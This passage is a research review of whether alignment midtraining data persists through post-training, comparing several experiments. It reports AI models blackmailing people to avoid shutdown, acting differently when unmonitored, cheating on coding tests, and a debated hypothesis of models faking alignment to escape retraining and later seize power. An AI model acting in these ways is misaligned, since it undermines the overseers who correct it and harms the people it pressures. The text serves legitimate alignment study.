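The cleanest comparison is between the two models that trained on their documents in the extra billion tokens, because they started from the same midtrained model and used equal amounts of synthetic text that differed only in content. On the article questions, they were 72.6 points apart before SFT and 30.5 points apart after DPO. Post-training therefore removed more than half of the difference but left a large one. The exact share is uncertain because the researchers worded the questions differently for base and post-trained models.

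This is good evidence that late pretraining data can have a lasting effect, and it doesn't depend on starting from an undertrained model. The researchers describe the extra tokens as the last 1 per cent of training, but a billion out of 551 billion is nearer 0.2 per cent. The synthetic documents alone were a relative dose of about 0.09 per cent. At almost the same dose and point in training, Lu and colleagues couldn't distinguish the effect of safety text on refusal from zero.

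The two results are compatible because the experiments measured different things. In the refusal experiment, SFT taught every branch to refuse, and the safety text could only change how well the refusal lasted. In the 6.9B experiment, the documents themselves taught the tested behaviour, and the safety examples in post-training didn't target it, so post-training was much less likely to change it. A dose too small to protect refusal could still leave a visible preference.

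### How much depends on timing?

Before SFT, the later the aligned documents came, the lower the misalignment rate. This pattern did not hold after DPO. On the article questions, the model trained on the documents last went from 0.9 to 15.2 per cent, while the one trained on them throughout went from 9.2 to only 13.2 per cent. A developer who chose between the base models by their scores would have picked the first and ended up with a model no better than the other, and perhaps slightly worse.

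The two-point gap at the end is too small to show that training on the documents throughout is better. With a system prompt describing the model as helpful, honest and harmless, the two rates were 9.3 and 9.4 per cent. The researchers also made the comparison with models trained on web text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. Among these, the model trained on the documents last did better without a system prompt (11.9 per cent against 15.6) but worse with any of the three prompts they tried.

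Training on the documents only during midtraining gave the highest rate of the three on the article questions under every system prompt, with or without filtering. The synthetic documents made up about 1 per cent of the text in midtraining and half of the extra billion tokens at the end. The result could mean that the last text matters most, or that documents have more effect when they are concentrated. The extra block also made training slightly longer.

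None of these models was trained on the documents early and then on a long stretch of ordinary text. The experiment therefore can't show whether later pretraining would erase the effect, as it did in the order test on refusal.

When the researchers first shared their results online, a commenter questioned whether the timing mattered. He suggested training an ordinary pretrained model on the same synthetic documents before starting post-training, and gave even odds that the benefit would last as well as when the documents had been there from the start. The models trained on the extra billion tokens are close to this control, and their results mostly support his doubt about timing. Content seems to matter more than an early start, at least if the documents come before SFT. The experiment didn't include a model trained on the same documents after SFT, so it is still unclear whether they need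 to be part of pretraining.

The same commenter suspected that the effect was large because the documents were so similar to the test questions. Results on the textbook questions partly address this concern, since the models differed nearly as much there. But a language model wrote those questions in the same two-answer format, and they cover similar dangers. Two less similar sets of documents, public-domain novels rewritten to include friendly AI characters and new stories about a virtuous entity with an invented name, were much less effective than the scenario-based ones. The researchers suggest that this is because most of the text in fiction is plot and scenery.

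This loosely resembles the refusal experiment, where text about particular harmful requests gave protection and general prose about AI behaviour didn't, although the documents differed in many other ways.

Other effects faded more. Post-training removed most of the differences between models on a test of manipulative, narcissistic and psychopathic traits. It also reduced the benefit of filtering out discussion of AI, which lowered the misalignment rate on the article questions by 13.8 points before SFT but only 4.1 points afterwards.

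The post-training was also fairly light, and a fuller version might have left less of the original gap. When the researchers gave the same test to released models, the 7B Olmo 3 model, which was trained without the synthetic documents, had a misalignment rate of 15.2 per cent, the same as the model trained on aligned documents last. The released model differs in many other ways, but its score shows that a 7B model can reach this rate with different training.

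### A pair that matched before SFT

The most interesting comparison for path dependence is between the model trained with no synthetic documents and the one trained on misaligned documents throughout. After the same SFT and DPO, the first model's misalignment rate on the textbook questions fell from 39.6 to 29.2 per cent, while the second's fell from 40.1 to 19.0 per cent. With a system prompt identifying the model as an AI assistant, the final rates were 38.8 and 19.1 per cent, a gap of almost 20 points.

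So two base models with nearly equal scores responded very differently to identical post-training. The one trained on text about misbehaving AI ended up better behaved, the opposite of what the self-fulfilling account predicts. It may have learned to recognise bad options, which could have made it easier to train away from them. The researchers cite earlier studies in which some toxic text in pretraining led to safer models. But this explanation is incomplete, because models trained on misaligned documents only late in training finished with higher misalignment rates than the baseline. Those models also saw far fewer such documents.

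The models' scores matched before SFT, not after it, so this isn't an imprint. The match is also weaker than it looks, because models can get the same score for different reasons. A model that guesses on 80 questions out of 100 and picks the aligned answer on the other 20 will have a misalignment rate of about 40 per cent. So will a model that understands every question but deliberately chooses the worse answer on 40 of them. Post-training that teaches models to read questions carefully could affect these two models very differently. The baseline model was also the most inclined to choose an answer by its position in the list, which pulls a score towards 50 per cent.

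On the article questions, the same two models were 6.1 points apart before SFT, so whether they matched depends on which questions one counts. Each model also came from a single pretraining run, so the published error bars cover variation from the wording and order of the questions but not variation between training runs. A gap of 10 or 20 points is probably too big to be random variation between runs, but nobody knows how large that variation is on this test.

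The models also differed in general ability. On seven capability tests after post-training, the baseline averaged 49 per cent and the models trained on aligned documents averaged 45 to 47. The largest gap was on a test of everyday physical reasoning, where the baseline scored 66 per cent and the model trained on the documents throughout scored 55. The researchers consider these losses minor and think a better mix of data could avoid them.

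### Does harmless fine-tuning bring the old behaviour back?

An early online summary of the 6.9B experiment reported clearer signs of a hidden difference. After post-training, the researchers fine-tuned the models on about 120 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python problems. The baseline and the model trained with misaligned documents returned to roughly their misalignment rates from before SFT, while the models trained with filtered text or aligned documents became slightly less misaligned. This suggested that post-training had only hidden what the models learned earlier, and that harmless training could reveal it.

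In the current version of the paper, the researchers report the opposite. They fine-tuned for about six times as long, on 728 million tokens of the same two kinds of material, and the models generally kept the misalignment rates they had at the end of post-training. They now report no sign of the elasticity that Ji and colleagues had predicted.

Longer fine-tuning should have given the models more chance to revert, so the amount of training probably didn't cause the change. The post-training results also changed. In the early summary, the model with misaligned documents finished 14 points worse than the baseline (60 per cent against 46), but in the current version it finished 8 points better on the article questions. Whatever caused the change, the early result is no longer good evidence for an imprint, and people who cite the experiment as proof that models revert to their pretraining are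 relying on a finding the researchers have replaced.

The new result supports visible persistence, since the benefit of the aligned documents lasted through a third kind of training. It doesn't show that those documents made the models respond better to that training, because if no model's behavior changes, all the models have responded in the same way.

Fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, can make it misbehave in unrelated situations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In a harsher test, the researchers fine-tuned their models on data of this kind. They report that the aligned documents didn't mitigate the effect either, even though models trained on those documents started with better scores.

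### A constitution in midtraining

Another team worked with a much larger model, the 120-billion-parameter base version of Nemotron-3-Super. They had a Claude model write 394 million tokens of training documents about 40 values from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. During midtraining, they trained the Nemotron model on an even mix of these documents and good-quality pretraining text, and trained a control model on the pretraining text alone.

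The constitutional model had four versions. Two were trained on documents ordered from the most central values to the most peripheral, and the other two on a uniform mix. Within each pair, only one version's documents included a passage of explicit reasoning about what to do. These choices had little lasting effect, so the team mostly compared the four versions as a group with the control.

They tested the models after midtraining, after SFT, and after further fine-tuning on GSM8K maths problems. One test put the model in a fictional situation where it could blackmail someone.

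| Stage | How much less often the constitutional models blackmailed |
|---|---|
| After midtraining | 18.5 points |
| After SFT | 18.7 points |
| After maths fine-tuning | 17.5 points |

SFT made every model more likely to blackmail, but the gap between the constitutional models and the control hardly changed. At all three stages, the constitutional models also gave significantly more aligned answers to questions about the values in their documents and to new AI safety questions. They did no worse than the control on average across four capability tests.

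This is the best evidence here that visible effects of midtraining can survive in a large model. It isn't evidence of an imprint, though, because later training moved the constitutional models and the control by almost the same amount. The gap between them changed by only 0.2 points during SFT and −1.2 points during maths fine-tuning.

The dose was also tiny. The documents came to 137 million tokens without the reasoning passages and 258 million with them. If the base model had read even 4 trillion tokens, as the finished OLMo 2 1B had, the larger amount would be a relative dose of less than 0.007 per cent. Lu and colleagues found almost no protection at about twice that dose. As in the 6.9B experiment, a small amount of late text may be enough to shift a default behaviour but not to protect refusal.

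### Tests where the advantage disappeared

On three other tests, the constitutional models did better right after midtraining but not after SFT. These tests measured whether a model behaved differently when told that nobody was monitoring it, how it responded to pressure over two turns of conversation, and how it chose between conflicting values. The team suggests that midtraining documents can teach a model what it should do by default, but that sticking to this under pressure is harder and needs something more.

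These failures are more useful than the successes for detecting imprints. The constitutional models and the control were midtrained on different data, but they no longer differed significantly after SFT, and both then went through the same maths fine-tuning. If SFT had only hidden the difference, the fine-tuning might have brought it out again, but it didn't on any of the three tests.

That is weak evidence against imprints in larger models, since the models may not have matched closely after SFT. Maths fine-tuning may also have had little effect on these behaviours in any model, in which case it couldn't have revealed a difference between the models. A fairer test would use an update that substantially changes how the control behaves under pressure, then check whether the constitutional models change less.

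The team acknowledges that its post-training was orders of magnitude smaller than the largest open runs, and that it used SFT without DPO. It also did not put the constitutional content into SFT for comparison, so midtraining may not have been necessary for the gains. The four constitutional models give a rough idea of how much results vary among such models, but the team used only one kind of control. If that control was unusually prone to blackmail, the gap between it and each of the four models would be overstated.

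### Reinforcement learning at Anthropic

Neither experiment included reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, the 6.9B experiment and other earlier work also left open whether these interventions scale to frontier models, last through the reasoning-focused post-training those models receive, and matter in realistic agentic tasks.

The nearest evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which revisits Anthropic's finding from a year earlier that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. According to a summary by the blogger ice-ice-bear (2026), the researchers tested whether better behaviour would survive reinforcement learning by preparing versions of a Haiku-class model, the smallest kind of Claude, from different starting data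 sets, then training them in environments aimed at harmlessness. The versions that began better aligned stayed ahead throughout on tests of agentic misalignment and adherence to the constitution, and in an automated alignment assessment.

This too is visible persistence, because the versions differed before reinforcement learning began. The training also pushed in the direction the researchers wanted. Training with rewards unrelated to harmlessness, like the arithmetic in the refusal experiment, or with rewards for behaviour that conflicted with it, would be a harder test of whether an early advantage lasts. The starting data also combined documents about the constitution with high-quality transcripts, so the lead could have come partly from the transcripts, which are closer to SFT than to pretraining.

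The summary also mentions a 3.4-fold reduction on one evaluation from training data unrelated to it. The team behind the 120B experiment cites what looks like the same result, a fall in blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent after training on constitutional content that didn't directly target blackmail. This suggests that training documents don't always need to closely resemble the test questions to work, at least in Anthropic's models.

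### How close do these experiments come to testing for an imprint?

None of the experiments on larger models compares models that differ only in their earlier data and match after SFT, with enough repeated runs to rule out chance.

| Experiment | Did models match after SFT? | Did only the data differ? | Which training did the researchers repeat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, 1B models | Within 1.3 points on refusal | Yes | SFT and the next stage, three times |
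| Documents about AI, 6.9B models | One pair matched before SFT, on one set of questions | Yes, between the models with extra tokens; the baseline had no extra tokens | None |
| Constitution, 120B models | No significant difference on three tests | Yes, against the control | Four related versions, but one kind of control |

The paper on the 6.9B experiment argues that aligned documents in pretraining might help even if post-training alone could produce equally good scores, though the experiment didn't test this. Some researchers worry that a model could pick up an unwanted goal early in post-training and then pretend to be aligned so that further training doesn't remove it. A model that starts post-training with better tendencies might be less likely to acquire such a goal. Two models could then look the same on every ordinary test even though only one was pretending to be aligned.

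In an online discussion of the paper, one critic replied that the documents can't help with this at all. He treated training as a process of weighing hypotheses. Let $A$ be the hypothesis that an AI system is sincerely well behaved and $B$ the hypothesis that it is pretending. After training data $D$, their relative probability is

$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)} = \frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(D\mid B)}\cdot\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

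A clever pretender behaves well whenever anyone could be checking, so a story about a well-behaved AI system fits both hypotheses equally well. The first fraction on the right is therefore 1, and the story doesn't change the relative probability of the two hypotheses.

A defender of the approach answered that the documents could include cases where pretending stops making sense, such as a system that has been in use for decades and has passed up many good chances to seize power. If a pretender would have taken each chance with probability one half, passing up ten of them raises the odds that the system is sincere about a thousandfold. The critic replied that the dangerous kind of pretender would wait for a situation that nobody can test, so evidence against that kind builds up slowly or not at all.

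Both sides reason about an idealised learner, and real training may not weigh hypotheses this way. But their exchange shows that a useful experiment would need an update that affects the two kinds of model differently, because a test on which both behave the same can't distinguish them.

Other researchers could start looking for such differences without pretraining anything. Both teams released their models, and the 6.9B collection includes many versions that differ only in which documents they read and when. Someone could run the same SFT on all of them, find pairs that match on refusal and on questions with more than two possible answers, confirm each match on fresh questions, and then give each pair several different updates. With only one pretraining run per version, the results wouldn't be conclusive, but they would show which comparisons are worth repeating.

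## What can override the effects of late pretraining data?

Several visible effects of midtraining in the 6.9B and 120B models survived fairly light post-training. Other kinds of later training preserve much less of midtraining's effect. In one experiment with a 110B model, changing 164 of 8,192 fine-tuning examples reduced how often the model followed the rules in its midtraining documents from 90 to 13 per cent.

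Such results may count against the refusal experiment, depending on whether the training targeted the behaviour or affected it in passing. Training targets a behaviour if its examples or rewards directly favour or discourage it, and affects a behaviour in passing if the change is a by-product of learning something else, as when arithmetic training made models refuse less.

### Reasoning training at OpenAI

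OpenAI tested whether the synthetic documents from the 6.9B experiment would have a lasting effect in a model built like o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models. Starting from a pretrained model of that size, the researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) about aligned AI systems and a second on the same number of documents about misaligned systems. They gave a third copy neither set. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on maths, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training. The three models ended up about equally capable.

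| Kind of test | Aligned against misaligned documents | Compared with no documents |
|---|---|---|
| Two-answer questions from the 6.9B experiment | Aligned documents better | The model without documents scored in between |
| Seven chat tests | Similar on five, and each better on one | Both kinds of document as good or better |
| Agentic tests | No significant difference on average | No significant difference on average |

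Even on the two-answer questions, the gap was smaller than in the 6.9B experiment, where OpenAI puts the alignment scores at about 60 per cent with misaligned documents and 75 per cent with aligned ones. All three of OpenAI's own models scored much higher. The gap was smaller still on the textbook questions, which are slightly less like the documents.

The chat tests included blackmail, deception and compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models. Scores improved during reinforcement learning on every chat test except blackmail. The agentic tests measured secret rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding problems. OpenAI concludes that additional reinforcement learning mattered more than the documents did for both sets of tests.

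This doesn't establish that reinforcement learning erased an effect on those tests, because the documents describe fictional dilemmas and may never have influenced how the model behaves as a coding agent. OpenAI suggests both that the effects fade during reasoning training and that they weaken as the tests become less like the documents. Testing the models on the same tasks after SFT but before reinforcement learning would help separate these two explanations.

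The dose may also have been too small, as OpenAI acknowledges. If the model had already read at least 4 trillion tokens, the 340 million tokens in this dose would be a relative dose of less than 0.01 per cent. Lu and colleagues found almost no protection at a slightly higher dose.

### Two motives that fit the same examples

In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied a case where the later training data doesn't determine a model's motive. Their models act as dispatchers who assign trading voyages to ships' crews. They can choose the cheapest crew to maximise profit, or choose by following a fictional charter that never mentions cost.

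The charter first rules out crews that aren't skilled enough, have already made three voyages that week, or lack a required specialty. Of the remaining crews, it picks the one with the fewest voyages that year. It breaks ties by the longest wait since the last assignment, then by the most deferrals that quarter, and finally by registry rank.

The researchers midtrained some models on invented workplace documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They mixed each set equally with ordinary pretraining text, and trained control models on the ordinary text alone. They then gave every model the same instruction tuning and trained it on 8,192 examples of the dispatch task.

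In the ambiguous version of these examples, both motives lead to the same choice. In one, five crews bid for a five-day voyage of difficulty 4 with three sailors. Only a crew called Kest has enough skill, and its total price of 405 coins is also the lowest (the next lowest is 510), so a model can learn to answer "Kest" for either reason.

The researchers then tested the models on voyages where the two motives conflict. In a second version of the fine-tuning, they replaced 164 of the ambiguous examples with ones whose answers contradicted the model's midtraining documents. The table gives results for the largest amount of midtraining at which they trained all three kinds of model.

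| Model | Motive in the documents | Follows it after ambiguous examples | Control | Follows it with 164 opposing examples | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air (110B) | Charter | 90% | 37% | 13% | 5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (110B) | Profit | 92% | 55% | 46% | 9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Charter | 75% | 43% | 5% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Profit | 84% | 47% | 17% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Charter | 65% | 22% | 9% | 8% |
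| Gemma 3 12B | Profit | 81% | 69% | 26% | 28% |

The ambiguous examples provide strong evidence of path dependence in a large model. After identical training, the GLM model given charter documents chose the charter's crew 90 per cent of the time, and the one given profit documents did so 5 per cent of the time. Before that training, the rates were 33 and 19 per cent, though more than a quarter of the models' answers were unreadable. The result isn't an imprint, because some of the difference was already visible and a quiz about the charter would have revealed more of it.

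The opposing examples removed most of the effect in five of the six rows. These 164 examples were only 2 per cent of the total, but they were the only ones that gave any information about which motive to follow. An ideal learner would weigh them against whatever preference it had acquired in midtraining. If each one made the profit motive 1.1 times as likely relative to the charter, all 164 would multiply the odds in favour of the profit motive by about six million. Real training isn't ideal inference, but this calculation makes it less surprising that 2 per cent of the examples had such a large effect.

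More midtraining helped only a little. A GLM model given a billion tokens of charter documents, counting repeats, instead of 190 million still followed the charter only 17 per cent of the time after training on the opposing examples. In another test, a mix of 10 per cent charter examples, 10 per cent profit examples and 80 per cent ambiguous ones also removed most of the benefit of midtraining, even though the clear examples were evenly split.

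### A head start or resistance?

Baines and colleagues describe the opposing examples as erasing the effect of midtraining and reversing the models' preferences in both directions. Their results don't fully support this for the GLM model midtrained on profit documents, which still chose the cheapest crew more often than the charter's crew (46 per cent against 38). The control model, trained on the same opposing examples, chose the cheapest crew only 9 per cent of the time.

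Midtraining made a 37-point difference both after the ambiguous examples (92 against 55) and after the opposing ones (46 against 9). The documents' effect therefore persisted in full, but they hadn't made the motive any harder to shift, since both models scored 46 points lower after the opposing examples. This was the only clear case of its kind, and it may be partly due to chance because most results in the study come from a single training run.

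The researchers found a similar pattern when they repeated an earlier experiment on model spec midtraining, which uses documents explaining how a developer wants its model to behave. When the fine-tuning data fully agreed with the specification, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model misbehaved in 6 per cent of agentic tests with this midtraining and 44 per cent without it. When 2 per cent of the data contradicted the specification, the rates were 31 and 65 per cent. The midtrained model still behaved much better, but its rate rose by 25 points, compared with 21 for the other model. With 20 per cent contradictory data, the midtrained model misbehaved in 67 per cent of tests, as often as the original instruction-tuned model.

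They also tested directly whether midtraining changes a model's response to fine-tuning. Let $T_{mf}$ be a model's score for some attitude, where $m$ is 1 if the model had the midtraining and 0 if not, and $f$ does the same for the fine-tuning. The interaction is

$$I = (T_{11} - T_{10}) - (T_{01} - T_{00})$$

The first bracket is the effect of fine-tuning on a midtrained model, and the second is its effect on a model without midtraining. If midtraining changes only where the model starts, and not how much fine-tuning changes it, $I$ is zero. Protection in the refusal experiment is the same kind of difference, with web text as the baseline.

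In this test, midtraining documents linked a liking for cream cheese to either affordability or pro-American attitudes, and fine-tuning taught only the liking. The interaction was clearly positive in six of the twelve combinations of model and attitude, marginal in one, and indistinguishable from zero in five. The largest was about 0.20. Midtraining therefore sometimes changes how a model responds to later data, but the effect varied between models, and each result came from one run.

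*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found a larger benefit under openly harmful training. Its midtraining was designed to limit what a model learns from later unsafe examples. After fine-tuning on risky advice, one such model gave misaligned answers 21 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent without the intervention. On less similar tests, the rates were 17 and 41 per cent. Changing the prompts during fine-tuning, a simpler method, worked better on the first kind of test and about as well on the second. Still, a later update that targets a behaviour doesn't always cancel earlier training.

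### Rules that appeared only in the documents

Developers can't demonstrate every behaviour they want, so they may hope that midtraining documents will cover what the fine-tuning examples leave out. To test this, Baines and colleagues included two of the charter's seven rules in the midtraining documents but not in the fine-tuning: the limit of three voyages a week and the tie-break on deferrals. All the fine-tuning examples now followed the charter, so the later training supported the documents.

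Models learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, with or without charter documents. On the two rules that weren't demonstrated, midtraining raised the GLM model's score from 19 to 53 per cent and Gemma 3 27B's from 26 to 37 per cent. Even after this gain, the GLM model broke these rules nearly half the time, so it isn't a reliable dispatcher.

Part of the gain came from worked examples inside the documents. When the researchers replaced the examples for the two rules with general descriptions of equal length, the gain shrank in both models. When they removed all worked examples from the documents for Gemma 3 12B and then fine-tuned it on ambiguous data, the model followed the charter 37 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent with the usual documents and 22 per cent in the control. The documents may therefore work partly as early demonstrations of the task.

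A second task, with an invented programming language called Python 4, showed that later training can also weaken rules that its examples don't demonstrate. The midtraining documents covered eight unusual rules, but the fine-tuning examples used only four. The table shows how often models applied the other four on problems designed to need them. Larger models had more midtraining on Python 4: 200 million tokens for GLM, 56 million for the 31B Gemma and 22 million for the 12B Gemma, counting repeats.

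| Model | Before fine-tuning | After 256 examples | After 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air (110B) | 75% | 68% | 50% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60% | 59% | 24% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 48% | 25% | 9% |

None of the fine-tuning examples contradicted the missing rules, so this change was more incidental than the one caused by opposing examples in the dispatch task. The amount of midtraining seemed to matter for GLM. A version trained on about a fifth as many Python 4 tokens fell from 41 to 11 per cent, losing a much larger share of what it had learned. But the two versions had very different starting scores, so the comparison doesn't show whether models with equal starting scores would have lost different amounts.

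### A weaker effect under reinforcement learning

For reinforcement learning, Baines and colleagues needed a model that could already reason well. They midtrained the base version of a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model and added the resulting change in weights to the released instruction-tuned version.

After supervised training on ambiguous examples, the model pretrained on charter documents chose the charter's crew 40 per cent of the time, and the control model did so 20 per cent of the time. The paper's text gives the advantage as 34 points, but its full results show 20. With GRPO on the same task without written reasoning, the advantage was only 8 points, and both models mostly chose the cheapest crew. When the models could reason before answering, the charter documents gave a moderate advantage before GRPO and a slightly smaller one afterwards.

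The midtrained model's reasoning often included charter rules, sometimes in phrases that had appeared only in the midtraining documents. The model would use these rules to narrow down the crews and then choose the cheapest anyway. Baines and colleagues don't know whether the model failed to recall some of the rules or ignored them.

Ambiguous rewards may still favor one approach. Adding up five prices is probably easier than applying seven rules in order, so a model that looked for the cheapest crew might have found the correct answer more often at first. GRPO would then have strengthened that approach, even though following the charter led to the same answers. The researchers didn't test this explanation. The charter model also had nearly four times as much midtraining as the control, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

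### Reciting the charter while breaking it

The GLM model trained with 164 profit examples followed the charter in 13 per cent of the test assignments, but an ordinary conversation wouldn't have revealed the problem. Baines and colleagues compared it with a GLM model trained on the same charter documents but fine-tuned only on ambiguous examples. The two models did almost equally well on a multiple-choice quiz with 14 questions on each rule, recited about the same number of rules when asked how they would choose a crew, and expressed about the same preference for following rules over making money.

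This result is mixed evidence for path dependence. As in the refusal experiment, two models performed similarly on tests that a developer might trust and then behaved very differently. But the two branches in the refusal experiment had different pretraining and the same later training, whereas these models had the same midtraining and behaved differently because of 2 per cent of the later examples. A developer who knew only what data these models were trained on last before SFT would have expected them to behave alike.

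The chat tests also measured something different from the assignments, since a model can know a rule without following it. Testing the model on a few assignments where the motives conflict would have revealed this difference immediately. The refusal experiment, by contrast, measured the same behaviour before and after the update.

The later training changed the model's behavior but didn't remove its knowledge of the charter, which might make the charter easier to restore. Researchers could test this by giving a small number of charter examples to both the GLM model that had switched to profit and a control that followed the charter equally rarely. If the GLM model learned to follow the charter faster than the control, its midtraining would still be having an effect, as earlier safety training did in Huang and colleagues' experiment, where models relearned it faster. Simple reminders don't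 seem to be enough. Telling Gemma 3 27B models trained on charter documents to follow the charter by name made no significant difference, and only a full list of the rules did.

### SFT and opinions

SFT can also affect the opinions a model expresses more than any other stage. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and tested them throughout post-training. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and sampled five answers to each. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. A drift is the change in the average probability of a stance.

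The choice of SFT data made a large difference, even between two data sets that weren't designed to teach political opinions. After SFT on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, the 3B Llama model's average probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 38 points, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. After SFT on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, neutrality hardly changed and support rose by 15 points.

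The next stage used standard preference data, including UltraFeedback. Bhatia and colleagues report that it caused little or no drift, which fits some of their results but understates the drift in others. DPO changed no stance by more than 13 points on the three topics they tabulate. But on climate change, support rose by 20 points under PPO, an older form of reinforcement learning, and by 27 points under SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. Both shifts are larger than the one Alpaca caused on immigration.

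The researchers attribute the generally small drifts to the data, in which preferred and rejected answers usually express similar opinions. They therefore wrote new pairs for 9,453 prompts, with one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. When the supportive answers were preferred, DPO raised the Llama model's support on immigration by 53 points and SimPO raised it by 15. PPO left support unchanged, probably because it penalises moving far from the SFT model. So even training that targets an opinion may not change it if the algorithm keeps the model close to its starting point.

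Bhatia and colleagues didn't study pretraining, so their results don't show how much it contributes to a model's opinions. But they suggest that SFT is the stage most likely to override an opinion acquired earlier. Training on WildChat led both Llama and Qwen models to give many neutral answers, although the two families had different pretraining. An opinion that survived SFT would have a good chance of lasting through ordinary preference training, just as the gains from constitutional documents lasted through maths fine-tuning in the 120B experiment.

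Other behavior learned in SFT may be less stable than opinions. Both this study and the refusal experiment used DPO on UltraFeedback. DPO changed the tabulated opinions by at most 13 points but lowered refusal by 32 points in the web branch. The two experiments used different models, but the data may also affect refusal more than opinions, since its preference labels reward helpful answers and seldom favor one political view over another.

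### Do these results contradict the refusal experiment?

The opposing dispatch examples and the contrasting pairs of opinions target the behaviour that the researchers measured. In the refusal experiment, refusal fell only as a side effect. A simplified model illustrates why earlier training could matter less when later training targets the measured behaviour.

Let $m$ be the log-odds that a model shows some behaviour on a given prompt, and let $t$ be the amount of later training. If that training consists of examples of the opposite behaviour, the pressure to change is proportional to the probability $\sigma(m)$ that the model still gives to the old one. If the training is about something else, suppose it reduces the log-odds at a constant rate $k$, which depends on how far the old behaviour and the new task rely on the same weights:

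$$\frac{dm}{dt} = -\sigma(m) \quad\text{(targeted)} \qquad\qquad \frac{dm}{dt} = -k \quad\text{(in passing)}$$

Suppose two models start with log-odds of 3 and 2 for a behaviour, so they show it 95 and 88 per cent of the time. After 10 units of training that targets the behaviour, the rates are about 16 and 14 per cent, and the difference between the models has almost disappeared. Unrelated training can create a difference between models that started equal. If two models both start with log-odds of 3, and unrelated training lowers their log-odds by 0.2 and 0.3 per unit, they show the behaviour 73 and 50 per cent of the time after 10 units.

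The contrast is less sharp in real models, which can also differ in how fast they learn from targeted examples, but it explains how both sets of results could be right. Lu and colleagues found that the final window changed how much refusal their small models lost when later training was about something else. They didn't test whether safety text would protect a model from training on examples of compliance with harmful requests.

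Baines and colleagues found that a few clear post-training examples usually outweighed a large number of midtraining documents, in models of up to 110 billion parameters. The midtraining data still mattered a great deal when the post-training examples were ambiguous.

OpenAI's result is harder to reconcile with a general claim about late data, because its reasoning training didn't target alignment either. If late documents usually determined the side effects of later training, the aligned and misaligned versions might have differed consistently on the agentic tests. However, those models hadn't learned a shared safety behaviour during SFT that later training could weaken. The result therefore limits how far the refusal finding extends, but doesn't contradict it.

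Developers can't always tell which kind of update they are using. If 2 per cent of 60,000 preference pairs favoured compliance with a doubtful request, a data set meant to teach general helpfulness would contain 1,200 targeted examples. In the refusal experiment, any such pairs were the same for every branch, and the arithmetic tasks contained none.

### Giving equal models both kinds of update

To connect the two sets of results, researchers would need to give both kinds of update to large models that had different midtraining but score equally after SFT. The dispatch task almost provides such a pair. When all 8,192 fine-tuning examples followed the charter, the GLM model with charter documents and the control both chose the charter's crew 98 per cent of the time. The two models scored differently on the two undemonstrated rules, so the comparison would have to use the other five. Because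 98 per cent is close to the maximum, researchers should also check the match with repeated sampling or harder assignments.

One copy of each model would then train with GRPO on arithmetic problems, which never mention ships or crews. Other copies would train on sets of dispatch examples in which 0, 20, 80 or 164 favoured profit and the rest were ambiguous. The main measures would be how much each model's rate of following the charter fell after arithmetic training, and how many profit-favouring examples it took to halve that rate.

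The same design would work for refusal. Researchers could train copies of a larger model on either safety text or web text, give them identical SFT, and keep only pairs that refused equally often on fresh prompts. They would then compare the effects of further training on arithmetic with those of small doses of examples that comply with harmful requests. Starting from an early checkpoint would keep the compute for a 1 per cent window manageable, but at least one comparison should use a mature checkpoint. Each kind of midtraining would need several separate runs.

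If the safety models lost less refusal after arithmetic training but needed the same number of harmful examples to stop refusing, late data would affect only incidental changes to refusal. If they also needed more harmful examples, the safety text would have made refusal more resistant to change in general. If neither difference appeared in the mature models, even though arithmetic training had substantially reduced refusal, the original effect would probably be specific to small or undertrained models.
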